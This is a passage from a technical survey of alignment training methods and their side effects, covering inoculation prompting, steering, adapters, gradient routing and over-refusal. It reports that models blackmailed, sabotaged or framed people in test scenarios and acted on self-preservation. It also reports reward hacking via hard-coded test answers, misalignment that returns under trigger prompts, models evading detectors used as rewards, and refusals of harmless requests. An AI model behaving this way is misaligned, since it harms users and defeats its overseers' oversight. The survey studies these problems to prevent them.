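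GRPO, trained on the same data with a score that covered both aims, reached a similar safety score of 63.8 and kept helpfulness at 50.7. But its "safe compliance" score on another test fell from 95.0 to 51.8, while self-distillation left that score at 96.6. Each method damaged something that the other preserved, so a developer with only one of the two tests would have chosen a method without seeing the damage it did.

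Wen and colleagues attribute the problem to how the policy affects the model that reads it. A policy mostly describes what to avoid and gives little idea of what a good answer would be, so the safest response is a short refusal. Training then concentrates on the answers to which the model assigns the highest probability when given the policy. The answers shared few words with the policy, so copying was not the cause. To fix the problem, the team first fine-tunes the model on a mixture of policy-following and fuller answers, so that it can read the policy without becoming terse. They report that this improved both safety and helpfulness.

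Other teams have narrowed the instructions. *EOPSA* (2026) shows the model one hint for harmful requests, to refuse "with absolutely no partial compliance", and another for harmless requests, not to refuse or add disclaimers. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) chooses its safety instructions by how often they change the model's behaviour. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses a written policy, as Wen and colleagues did. All of these divide requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A request to sort names is harmless, and the fault lies in one part of the answer, which neither of EOPSA's hints would address. The sentence about the bigoted comment is more specific than any text these teams used, so it might do less damage, but no one has yet made that comparison.

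### Training on explanations

Training text can also include the reason, so that the model learns to give it. This is mainly a way to improve coverage. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a fault in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In 22% of test runs on fictional scenarios, the model blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to reach its goal.

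The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it behaved well, but the rate of harmful behaviour fell only to 15%. Then they generated new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The new answers showed the same good behaviour but also included the reasons for it, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. Nearly three times as much data of this kind reduced it to about 1%.

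A quite different dataset reached the same rate with 3 million tokens, one twenty-eighth as much text. In it, users describe their own dilemmas and the model gives them reasoned advice, so the model is never in the tempting situation itself. The model trained on this dataset also did best on a broader automated test of misbehaviour. Training directly on scenarios like the test had reduced the measured fault but had not improved behaviour much in unfamiliar situations. In the sorting script example, training on a discussion of why a racist joke is wrong might improve the model's comments, emails and stories more than training on another thousand clean scripts.

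The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the added instruction and later editing could also have improved the answers. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its written principles, the rate was 19%. Their comparisons concern alignment, so they also don't show whether the training affected the quality of the model's code.

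Explanations can also determine which property a model learns from an example. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents about the assistant's values, before any fine-tuning on behaviour. One set of documents attributed certain tastes in cheese to a preference for affordable things, and the other to a fondness for America. Both copies then learned from identical conversations in which the assistant expressed these tastes, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

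The conversations were as ambiguous as the mark on the sorting script, and the documents determined what the model learned from them. In principle, documents explaining that the assistant avoids insults because they demean people, and not because it dislikes comments, could resolve the ambiguity in training against bigotry. The method also worked on a more serious problem than preferences about cheese. When Li and colleagues combined documents on self-preservation with examples of good conduct, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the examples alone reduced it nearly as much. With enough examples that included written reasoning, though, one of the models did about as well without the documents.

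Part of the benefit of giving a reason may come from something other than its content. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics answers that ended in a box, and checked whether it would box its answers to other questions. It did so 10.3% of the time. The rate rose to 94.5% when each training answer began with "I always put my final answer in" a box. But it also rose to 62.5% when the opening sentence was only a statement that the question came from a larger set, and they have no explanation for this.

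They also measured side effects that Li and colleagues had not. Training on the explained examples, which Claude had written, lowered the Qwen model's score on a test of difficult science questions. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated requests recovered most of the loss and kept the good behaviour, while Claude Sonnet's answers to the same requests did not. The damage seems to come from imitating another model's style, so a developer could have the model write its own explanations. In smaller experiments, this preserved more ability, but the trained behaviour was weaker.

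### Warnings and negations

*Learning from Negative Examples* suggests that training a model on the bigoted script with a label saying that nobody should write such a thing would backfire. The paper fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on different kinds of text about insecure code, mixed with ordinary clean code, and counted how often the model then wrote insecure code.

| Text added to the training | Answers with insecure code |
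|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Insecure code without a warning | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with a warning not to use it | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, with no code | 33.3% |
| Passing mentions in stories and news | 23.3% |
| Extra examples of secure code | 10.0% |

Every answer from the model trained on warnings also included the warning. The difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is not statistically significant, but the rates would fit samples of only about 30 answers, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The warnings clearly failed to prevent most of the learning. De la Fuente and Conmy cite *Negation neglect*, a 2026 paper by Mayne and colleagues, for the related finding that models can fail to learn negations in their training data.

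These results are compatible with the success of explanations because the training rewarded different text. In the warning experiment, the model learned to predict both the warning and the code after it:

loss = −log P(warning) − log P(insecure code, given the warning).

When a model is trained to predict a warning followed by insecure code, the loss falls as it gets better at writing both, and nothing in the loss rewards leaving the code out. The model may understand the warning and still learn to write the code. In *Teaching Claude Why*, every action that the training made more likely was one that Anthropic wanted, and the reasons supported it. A faulty answer can safely appear in the training data if the model doesn't have to predict it. When Song and colleagues trained a model to predict critiques, the faulty answer was only context. In SDPO, the model rereads its faulty answer after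 seeing the criticism, and the training target is the lower probability it then gives that answer.

Conditional training also labels bad text and trains on it, but the user then prompts the trained model with the "good" marker. The model in the warning experiment had no such marker to steer it away from imitating the insecure examples, and it had learned to produce the warnings itself.

Mentioning a fault isn't always harmful either. Li and colleagues used documents that discussed fear of being shut down and explained why it leads to bad judgement, and the models became less likely to act on it. But examples of good conduct followed those documents, and the models were about ten times larger than the one in the warning experiment. The descriptions of security flaws had no such examples, and insecure code became somewhat more common even though the descriptions contained none. For the sorting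 script, the evidence favours explaining what a good comment does and giving a clean script as the example to imitate. If the insult has to appear, it should be in text that the model reads but does not learn to write.

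## Trials of methods that select what a model learns from an example

Written feedback changes a model's weights only through the text or predictions the model trains on. In February 2026, Goodfire proposed using a complaint such as "stop talking like a pirate" more directly. A developer would look inside the network to see what the model is about to learn from an example, keep the parts that fit the complaint and discard the others. The demonstration used the arithmetic text written in pirate speech.

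Goodfire first calculated the gradient of the training loss in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to. A sparse autoencoder then split the model's activity at each token into a few features. Each feature has a direction in the residual stream, an activation that measures how strongly it is present, and a label describing the texts in which it is active. The effect of the text on a feature is

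effect = average over tokens of [activation × (feature direction · gradient)].

Suppose the residual stream has two numbers instead of thousands, and the gradient at one token is (−3, −4), so the loss falls if either number rises. A feature for arithmetic with direction (1, 0) and activation 2 scores −6, and a feature for pirate speech with direction (0, 1) and activation 1 scores −4. Training on this token would strengthen both features.

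Goodfire warns that deleting the pirate component, which leaves a gradient of (−3, 0), eventually fails. The text is still full of pirate words, so making them more likely still lowers the loss. Suppose some unlabelled direction also makes pirate words more likely, but only a twentieth as fast. In ordinary training it hardly matters, because the labelled direction soon accounts for the pirate words and little loss remains to remove. If the model can't move along the labelled direction, the small gradient along the unlabelled one persists, and with enough steps the model learns to talk like a pirate that way.

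Goodfire's essay mentions algorithms that avoid this problem, but it doesn't describe them or give measurements of how well a model learned the arithmetic without the accent. It names several published methods as inspiration, and other teams have measured some of those.

### Asking for the fault during training

If deletion fails because training on the data still rewards the unwanted trait, a developer can try to remove the reward. In October 2025 two teams published a simple way to do this, called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training prompts, leaves the responses unchanged, and drops the instruction after training.

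Suppose a model is trained to imitate the sorting script, including its insult. Training pushes each token's score up by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so a slur with a probability of 0.05 is pushed up by 0.95. If an instruction in the prompt to include an insult raises the slur's probability to 0.80, the push falls to 0.20. The instruction doesn't mention sorting, so the heap sort's probability stays at 0.20 and its push stays at 0.80.

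In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, then tested it on general conversation. Without an inoculation prompt, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it almost never answered in Spanish in the test but still often used capitals. When they included an instruction to capitalise instead, it almost never used capitals but still often answered in Spanish. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it use capitals less often than it did without inoculation, but this didn't happen in a smaller Qwen model.

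A further experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that the prompt works by changing what the model expects. They first taught a Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, even though it doesn't mention a language. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment with an assistant called Alice who wrote in capitals.

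The instruction has to describe the trait the developer wants to block. When the team trained models on insecure code, an instruction to be malicious prevented most of the broad misalignment, but the models still wrote insecure code. In the sorting script example, a model given the same instruction might therefore still learn to write insulting comments, so asking for the insults themselves would be safer.

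Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to the case of the bigoted comment, in the other paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, chosen because they were both persuasive and abusive, so that it would learn the persuasion without the abuse. Four of the five inoculation prompts reduced harassment more than training normally and then asking the finished model to be polite. Persuasiveness rose slightly, but this is weak evidence that the model still learned to persuade, because another language model judged the replies and may have preferred polite ones.

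The evidence is better for code, where tests can check the skill. Wichers and colleagues trained a model only on solutions that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It had apparently still learned from the cheating solutions how to follow instructions and write valid Python.

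Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect how well it works. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Prompts that elicit more of the unwanted behaviour before training tend to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings, so a developer can screen candidate prompts before training. This screening doesn't help if the model ignores the instruction. Early experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training, and one inoculated Qwen model became more willing to follow harmful requests.

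Inoculation prompts differ in two ways from the warnings that failed to stop a model learning insecure code, so the two findings do not conflict. In the warning experiment, the model learned to write the warning and the code together. A model reads an inoculation prompt without learning to write it, and the prompt makes the fault more expected instead of condemning it.

### Steering vectors and adapters

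A prompt can only bring out a trait that the model will show on request. Preventative steering acts on the model's internal activity instead. Researchers average the activity over responses written under an "evil" instruction, subtract the average for responses written under a helpful one, and get a vector v. During training they add it to the activity h at one layer:

h → h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The vector supplies the unwanted trait, so the examples put less pressure on the weights to supply it. After training, the researchers remove the vector.

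*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences against emergent misalignment that could be used by a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. A good defence should stop bad behaviour from spreading but still let the model learn the customer's task, even if that task is to give bad legal advice. The table gives the paper's overall verdicts.

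| Method | Prevents broad misalignment | Learns harmless tasks | Learns the narrow bad task | Answers stay coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on drift from the original model | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Preventative steering | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Mixing in random harmless examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mixing in selected harmless examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

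The selected examples were those that an aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. Kaczér and colleagues left out refusals, which otherwise dominated the selection and made the trained model's answers less coherent. Inoculation prompting gave worse results in their tests than in those of Tan and colleagues, because it also interfered with the narrow task. It was less effective on a 7-billion-parameter model than on one with 32 billion.

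Preventative steering, which uses a vector to push a model towards bad behaviour during training, worked well when models imitated examples, but in reinforcement learning it could stop them from learning the task at all. A model in reinforcement learning has to produce good responses before training can reward them, and the vector probably makes them rare.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, put the unwanted trait into removable weights. They first train a low-rank adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They then attach and freeze it while they train a second adapter on data that show both the wanted and the unwanted trait. After training, they keep only the second adapter. A control adapter of the same size with random weights did no better than ordinary training, so the first adapter must have learned the trait for the method to help.

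In one of the nine tests, hate speech was the unwanted trait and writing in capitals was the wanted one. Inoculation prompting failed because the model, a safety-trained Qwen, refused to produce hate speech when a prompt asked for it. An adapter trained on hateful answers from another source suppressed the hate speech. This is one of the more relevant results because developers who want to remove bigotry from a modern chat model are likely to meet the same refusals.

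Another test used French answers in which a cipher shifted every letter. The aim was to teach the model to answer in French without teaching it the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model learned to answer in French but didn't reliably learn the cipher, even though every training example combined the two and none contained ordinary French words.

Averaged over the nine tests, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly, but it kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. Riché and colleagues also tried versions with a gate, a small component that learns when to turn the adapter down. These versions kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. The margins of error are wide and the results varied a lot between tests, so the ranking is uncertain.

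### Traits that return under certain prompts

Inoculation can make a trait depend on the prompt without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 harmless-looking answers matching Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name in the format of those 90 examples. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, four of the ten models trained with it never called themselves Hitler, and three others did so in at most 1% of answers.

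When the system prompt contained the inoculation sentence, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Some models also adopted the persona with similar sentences, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", an instruction to do the opposite. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models and made others answer as Hitler 90% of the time. But a differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every training run, and the persona returned only with sentences very close to that prompt.

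This could be a problem in the sorting example, where a developer might inoculate a model with a request for bigoted comments and later give it a system prompt telling it never to write bigoted comments. Because the two sentences share most of their words, the system prompt might bring back the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

Dubiński and colleagues also cast doubt on the security-course control. After training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions were framed as preparation for a class. GPT-4o showed almost none of this effect.

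Diluting the bad examples has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. Its rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the usual questions but reached 22.3% when they used a system prompt to request each answer as a Python string. Checks for bigotry after training would need to cover contexts that resemble the training examples as well as ordinary conversation.

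The trait returned less often when the model trained on its own responses, which researchers call on-policy training. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt that asked for them. With that prompt in place, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own responses, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Under similar or opposite prompts, the model trained on its own responses gave no misaligned answers. On-policy training helped Qwen3-32B much less in a related test.

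Adapters have an advantage here because the developer removes them and no user's prompt can put them back. In three tests, Riché and colleagues found no new triggers for the basic adapter, and neither did an automated search for harmful prompts. The gated versions had some new triggers, though weaker than those from inoculation prompting. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing a model's reports about itself into the training data also reduces the return of misalignment under prompts similar to the inoculation prompt.

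### Limiting where and how far learning spreads

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) blocks the unwanted concept in the model's activity during training. Researchers find directions that represent the concept and collect them in a matrix Q, then remove that part of the activity at selected layers:

h → h − QQᵀh.

If Q contains the single direction (0, 1), an activity of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). Deleting part of a gradient still lets the model use the concept when it makes predictions. CAFT also removes the concept from the predictions, so the examples can't strengthen later layers' use of it. Researchers restore the normal activity after training.

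Training on the data still rewards the unwanted trait, so the model might learn it through directions that the researchers missed. Riché and colleagues found that CAFT on average gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than the adapters did, but they identified the directions differently from the method's inventors, which may have affected the result. In Nadaf's experiment on reckless advice, blocking directions prevented the broad misalignment but also harmed performance on the narrow task.

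A penalty on drift doesn't require anyone to identify the unwanted trait. It adds a term to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ × drift on neutral text.

The drift is the KL divergence between the new and original models' predictions, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Riché and colleagues measured drift on ordinary instructions and answers that showed neither trait. The penalty gave the worst average result of the methods they compared, even when they chose the best of three strengths for each test.

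The penalty limits the spread of good lessons as well as bad ones. If the wanted trait is speaking French, for example, a model that answers neutral prompts in French has drifted a long way, so the penalty discourages it. Riché and colleagues argue that testing such a penalty on emergent misalignment makes it look better than it is, because any method that stops learning from spreading will do well. In the sorting example, a penalty on drift in ordinary emails would favour specificity over coverage, because it would protect those emails from damage but might also preserve the model's tendency to write bigoted ones.

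Kaczér and colleagues calculated drift on the training examples, which is more restrictive. The penalty prevented broad misalignment, but the models had trouble learning an artificial arithmetic task that required them to behave very differently from before.

Gradient routing controls which part of a network learns from which data. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) use the whole network to make each prediction as usual, but block some of the gradients during backpropagation so that selected tokens update mainly one region. They delete that region after training. For the sorting script, a rater could select the insulting tokens by highlighting them.

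Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to write about forests. When every forest story was labelled, discarding those stories before training removed the ability most durably. When only some were labelled, gradient routing worked better. They suggest that once the selected region can predict forest words, it also helps with unlabelled forest stories, so the rest of the network learns less about forests. This effect, which they call absorption, could help with bigoted passages, since nobody can label them all. Routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data routed.

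They also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed the gradients for just 20 virology-related tokens to one region of it. Deleting that region initially raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and by 1.69 on virology text. A short period of training on ordinary text reversed most of this damage. After some retraining on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its starting value on virology text, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The gap was almost the same when they left the 20 tokens out of the loss, so the region had absorbed more than those tokens.

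Gradient routing has also worked with rewards, in a very simple game where an agent on a five-by-five grid could reach a diamond or a ghost. The researchers wanted it to choose the diamond, but in some episodes they could not see which one it had reached. When they penalised the ghost visits they could see, the agent learned to avoid the ghost only when they could see it. With gradient routing, the diamond visits they could see updated one module and the ghost visits they could see updated another. They then used only the diamond module. With 5% of the squares visible, gradient routing did about as well as the other methods did with 30% visible.

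These models learned the divided structure from the start. In a language model that is already trained, bigotry and harmless knowledge about ethnic groups are spread through shared weights, and routing later updates to a new region would not move either.

### Rewards from a detector inside the model

Goodfire's main published test of its approach concerns hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to correct its own long answers. They used probes, small networks that read a model's internal activity and estimate a single quantity. One probe finds each factual claim in an answer, and another estimates whether it is false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each claim that looks false.

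Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning uses those scores as part of the reward. These probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, labelled their training data with the help of web searches. Running the probes over 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini to produce every score.

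The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of that reduction came from correcting the model while it was answering. Of the 58 percentage points, 35 came from the model making fewer errors after a correction was inserted into its unfinished answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims without corrections. This last figure is the one comparable with results from the other methods, which change the model's own behaviour.

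The side effects were small. On ten standard benchmarks, the largest change was a drop from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, and no other score moved by more than a point. The trained model made about 63 factual claims per answer, as before, so it hadn't become more accurate by saying less. But its predictions changed only 10% to 20% more on unsupported claims than on supported ones, which suggests that much of the update also affected correct text. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so any systematic errors it makes would affect both.

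Critics object to any use of a detector as a training target. A model can earn a better score by dropping the behaviour or by continuing it in a form that the detector misses. If training favours the second option, the behaviour persists and developers can no longer rely on the detector to find it. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes (2026) accepts this objection for straightforward versions of the method, but defends research on designs in which the reward can't directly alter the internal activity that the detector reads. He warns that there could still be indirect ways around the detector.

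Prasad and colleagues reply that, with the frozen copy, the model has no way to disguise its own activity, and that the probes still worked on the trained model. They accept that longer training might change this. Goodfire also suggests using some internal tools for training and keeping others for testing. The results so far address the objection for only one behaviour and limited training. A bigotry detector would also need to be checked for the spurious correlations that affect reward models, since it might respond to any mention of an ethnic group.

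### From imitation to penalties

In most of these tests, the model imitates examples that contain a fault, and the method succeeds if the model doesn't learn the fault. In the original problem, by contrast, the model already has the fault, and a rater penalises a response that contains it. The grid game, the hallucination experiment and some of the tests by Kaczér and colleagues did use rewards, but none of them tried to protect good content from a penalty on the whole response.

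Inoculation does fit one version of the sorting problem. If an automatic test rewards the script because the code works, it also rewards the insult, and a prompt that asks for the insult could reduce how much the model learns to insult from that reward. Riché and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning. But a prompt that asks for the fault also makes the model produce more of it during training. Azarbal and colleagues deal with this by generating responses under a prompt that discourages the fault, then updating the model as if the prompt had encouraged it.

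The same mathematics suggests inoculating the good content when a response is penalised. Suppose the offending script has an advantage of −1.732 and the first token of its heap sort had a probability of 0.20. The penalty on that token is 1.732 × 0.80, or 1.39. If the update instead uses a prompt that asks for a heap sort, and the token's probability rises to 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.09. The slur's probability is still 0.05, so its penalty stays at 1.65. None of these teams tried this, and the results on returning traits suggest that the model might learn to avoid the slur only when someone asks for a heap sort.

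## Observations of released models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers could compare a trained model with a copy that hadn't received the training. They can rarely do this with released chatbots. Developers combine many kinds of feedback, often add filters and hidden instructions, and publish few details. An outsider can see a model's odd habit but usually can't tell which of several possible causes produced it.

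### Refusals of harmless requests

The best-documented side effect is over-refusal, in which a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests also refuses harmless ones that resemble them. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures this with 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. One of the safe questions is about how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program. Its unsafe counterpart replaces the process with a person. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model refused fully, with partial refusals in brackets. In a partial refusal, the model typically objects to the question but still answers it.

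| Model | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with its original system prompt | 38.0 (21.6) | 99.5 (0.5) |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0 (15.6) | 97.5 (2.5) |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 (0.8) | 23.5 (12.5) |
| Mistral 7B, with a safety prompt | 9.6 (9.2) | 87.5 (9.0) |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 (2.0) | 97.5 (2.0) |

The Python question is one of 25 that use words with a double meaning. Llama 2 with its original prompt fully refused seven of these and partly refused six. It also fully refused eight of 25 questions about historical events, a group that includes one about the Trail of Tears, the forced removal of Native Americans from their land. A sorting model that had learned to avoid mentions of ethnic groups instead of insults would fail in much the same way.

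Röttger and colleagues suspect that words such as "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe requests during Llama 2's safety training, so the model learned to react to the words themselves. That would be a case of correlated features, but Meta has not published the training data, so nobody outside the company can check. The system prompt also contributed, because removing it cut full refusals from 38% to 14%. Some refusals may be deliberate. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of the questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number, and OpenAI may have wanted it to be very cautious about privacy.

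Developers now report far lower rates on their own tests. In August 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of benign requests and Claude Opus 4 refused 0.05%. In July 2026, Anthropic described the over-refusal rate of Claude Opus 5 as among the lowest of any recent model. These tests use different questions from XSTest, so the figures don't measure how much over-refusal has fallen since 2023.

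The trade-off between the two kinds of error still appears in some 2026 models. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics but responded badly to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

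Adding safety training to an open model can also easily produce over-refusal. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. The original wrongly refused 3% of XSTest's safe questions, while versions trained with three published safety methods refused 30%, 39% and 61%. A fourth method, SafeChain, produced no false refusals on XSTest but made the model only slightly safer. All the versions started from the same model, so the added training must have caused the differences. However, all four methods train models to imitate safe answers, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of penalties.

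When Sun and colleagues trained the model with their method, it refused 42% of the safe questions. After they added harmless requests that look dangerous to the training data, it refused 10%, while its average safety score fell only from 99.0 to 96.1. This supports the idea that a model learns the intended property better when its training data includes harmless examples that share features with the harmful ones.

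A refusal can also come from outside the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter classifiers, separate programs that block many requests about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic says these will continue to block some benign uses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated the earlier Claude Fable 5, another Claude model answered about 8% of the tasks in its place. Another firm, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Someone who saw only the refusals might blame the model's training for blocks that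 came from a classifier.

### Safe completions

In 2025 OpenAI changed what its safety training rewards. Earlier models learned to classify a request as safe or unsafe, then to answer fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the outcome depended on wording as a result. OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed calculations for igniting a firework material from a distance when the request sounded like a technical exercise. It refused to give the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

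Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, one model scores how well the answer follows the safety policy and another scores how helpful it is, each from 0 to 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

A model can help by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safer alternative. Suppose a user asks for instructions that the policy forbids. A full answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal with a useful alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in safety training research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

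OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, which differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. In automatic grading, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful, although it gave slightly more of them in response to malicious requests.

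Yuan and colleagues found similar improvements from o3 to GPT-5, the first released model trained this way. Its safety score was 9 points higher on ambiguous requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. But GPT-5 is also more capable and had different training data, which could explain some of the gain. The test prompts all concerned sensitive subjects, so neither comparison shows whether the new training affected ordinary work such as programming.

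This approach suits the sorting script better than refusal training does, because the request is harmless and the fault is in the answer. But the reward is still a single number for the whole answer. If the three clean scripts scored 0.9 and the one with the insult scored 0, GRPO would penalise the correct code in that script exactly as much as before, because it divides by the spread of the rewards.

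### Losses of general ability

InstructGPT's training in 2022 lowered its scores on some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation, and mixing in pretraining text during training didn't fully reverse the drop. The benchmark prompts resembled pretraining text, so some of the drop may have come from the model learning to respond as an assistant rather than losing the ability.

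In the same year, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found that preference training made small models worse at many tasks but generally didn't harm large ones. Large models first fine-tuned on Python became somewhat better at programming. The raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness in conversation, so feedback on one kind of text doesn't necessarily make a model worse at another. But the experiment did not penalise answers that contained good code, as a rater of the sorting script would.

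Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have shown larger losses. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned s1.1, an open 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. It tried two datasets, one with a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, and another, SafeChain, with long reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first test on a smaller version of the model, then had the model rephrase the training responses in its own words. The table also includes two results from Sun and colleagues, who used GRPO with a single score for whether the whole response was safe. Each team used its own set of benchmarks, so scores from different teams are not comparable.

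| Team and model | Safety training | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, s1.1-32B | Short refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues, s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | Short refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | Short refusals, rephrased by the model | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Sun and colleagues, DeepSeek 7B | GRPO with one safety score | 65.5 | 61.8 |
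| Sun and colleagues, DeepSeek 14B | GRPO with one safety score | 73.4 | 72.5 |

Most of the accuracy lost by training on short refusals seems to come from how the examples were written. Rephrasing them recovered about three-quarters of it, while the average safety score fell only from 99.5 to 96.3. Xie and colleagues attribute the damage to the gap between the training text and what the model would have written itself. De la Fuente and Conmy had reached a similar conclusion about training on another model's explanations. Training a model to reason briefly about harmful requests may also make it reason too briefly about mathematics.

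Huang and colleagues found that training on SafeChain, a dataset containing responses from a DeepSeek model, lowered a related DeepSeek model's score on difficult science questions by only 1 point, compared with 7 points for s1.1. But the DeepSeek model was also less safe than s1.1 after this training, so the smaller drop may have been partly because it learned less from the data.

The GRPO results are closer to the sorting problem because the model learned from scores on its own responses. It lost 3.7 points at 7 billion parameters and 0.9 at 14 billion, much less than s1.1 lost from imitating short refusals. These smaller losses are consistent with the evidence that penalties on fresh samples do relatively little harm.

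Sun and colleagues tried to prevent even this loss by comparing the gradient for safety, g₁, with the gradient for reasoning, g₂. If their inner product is negative, a step that improves safety would make reasoning worse, so the method removes the part of the safety gradient that conflicts:

corrected g₁ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂.

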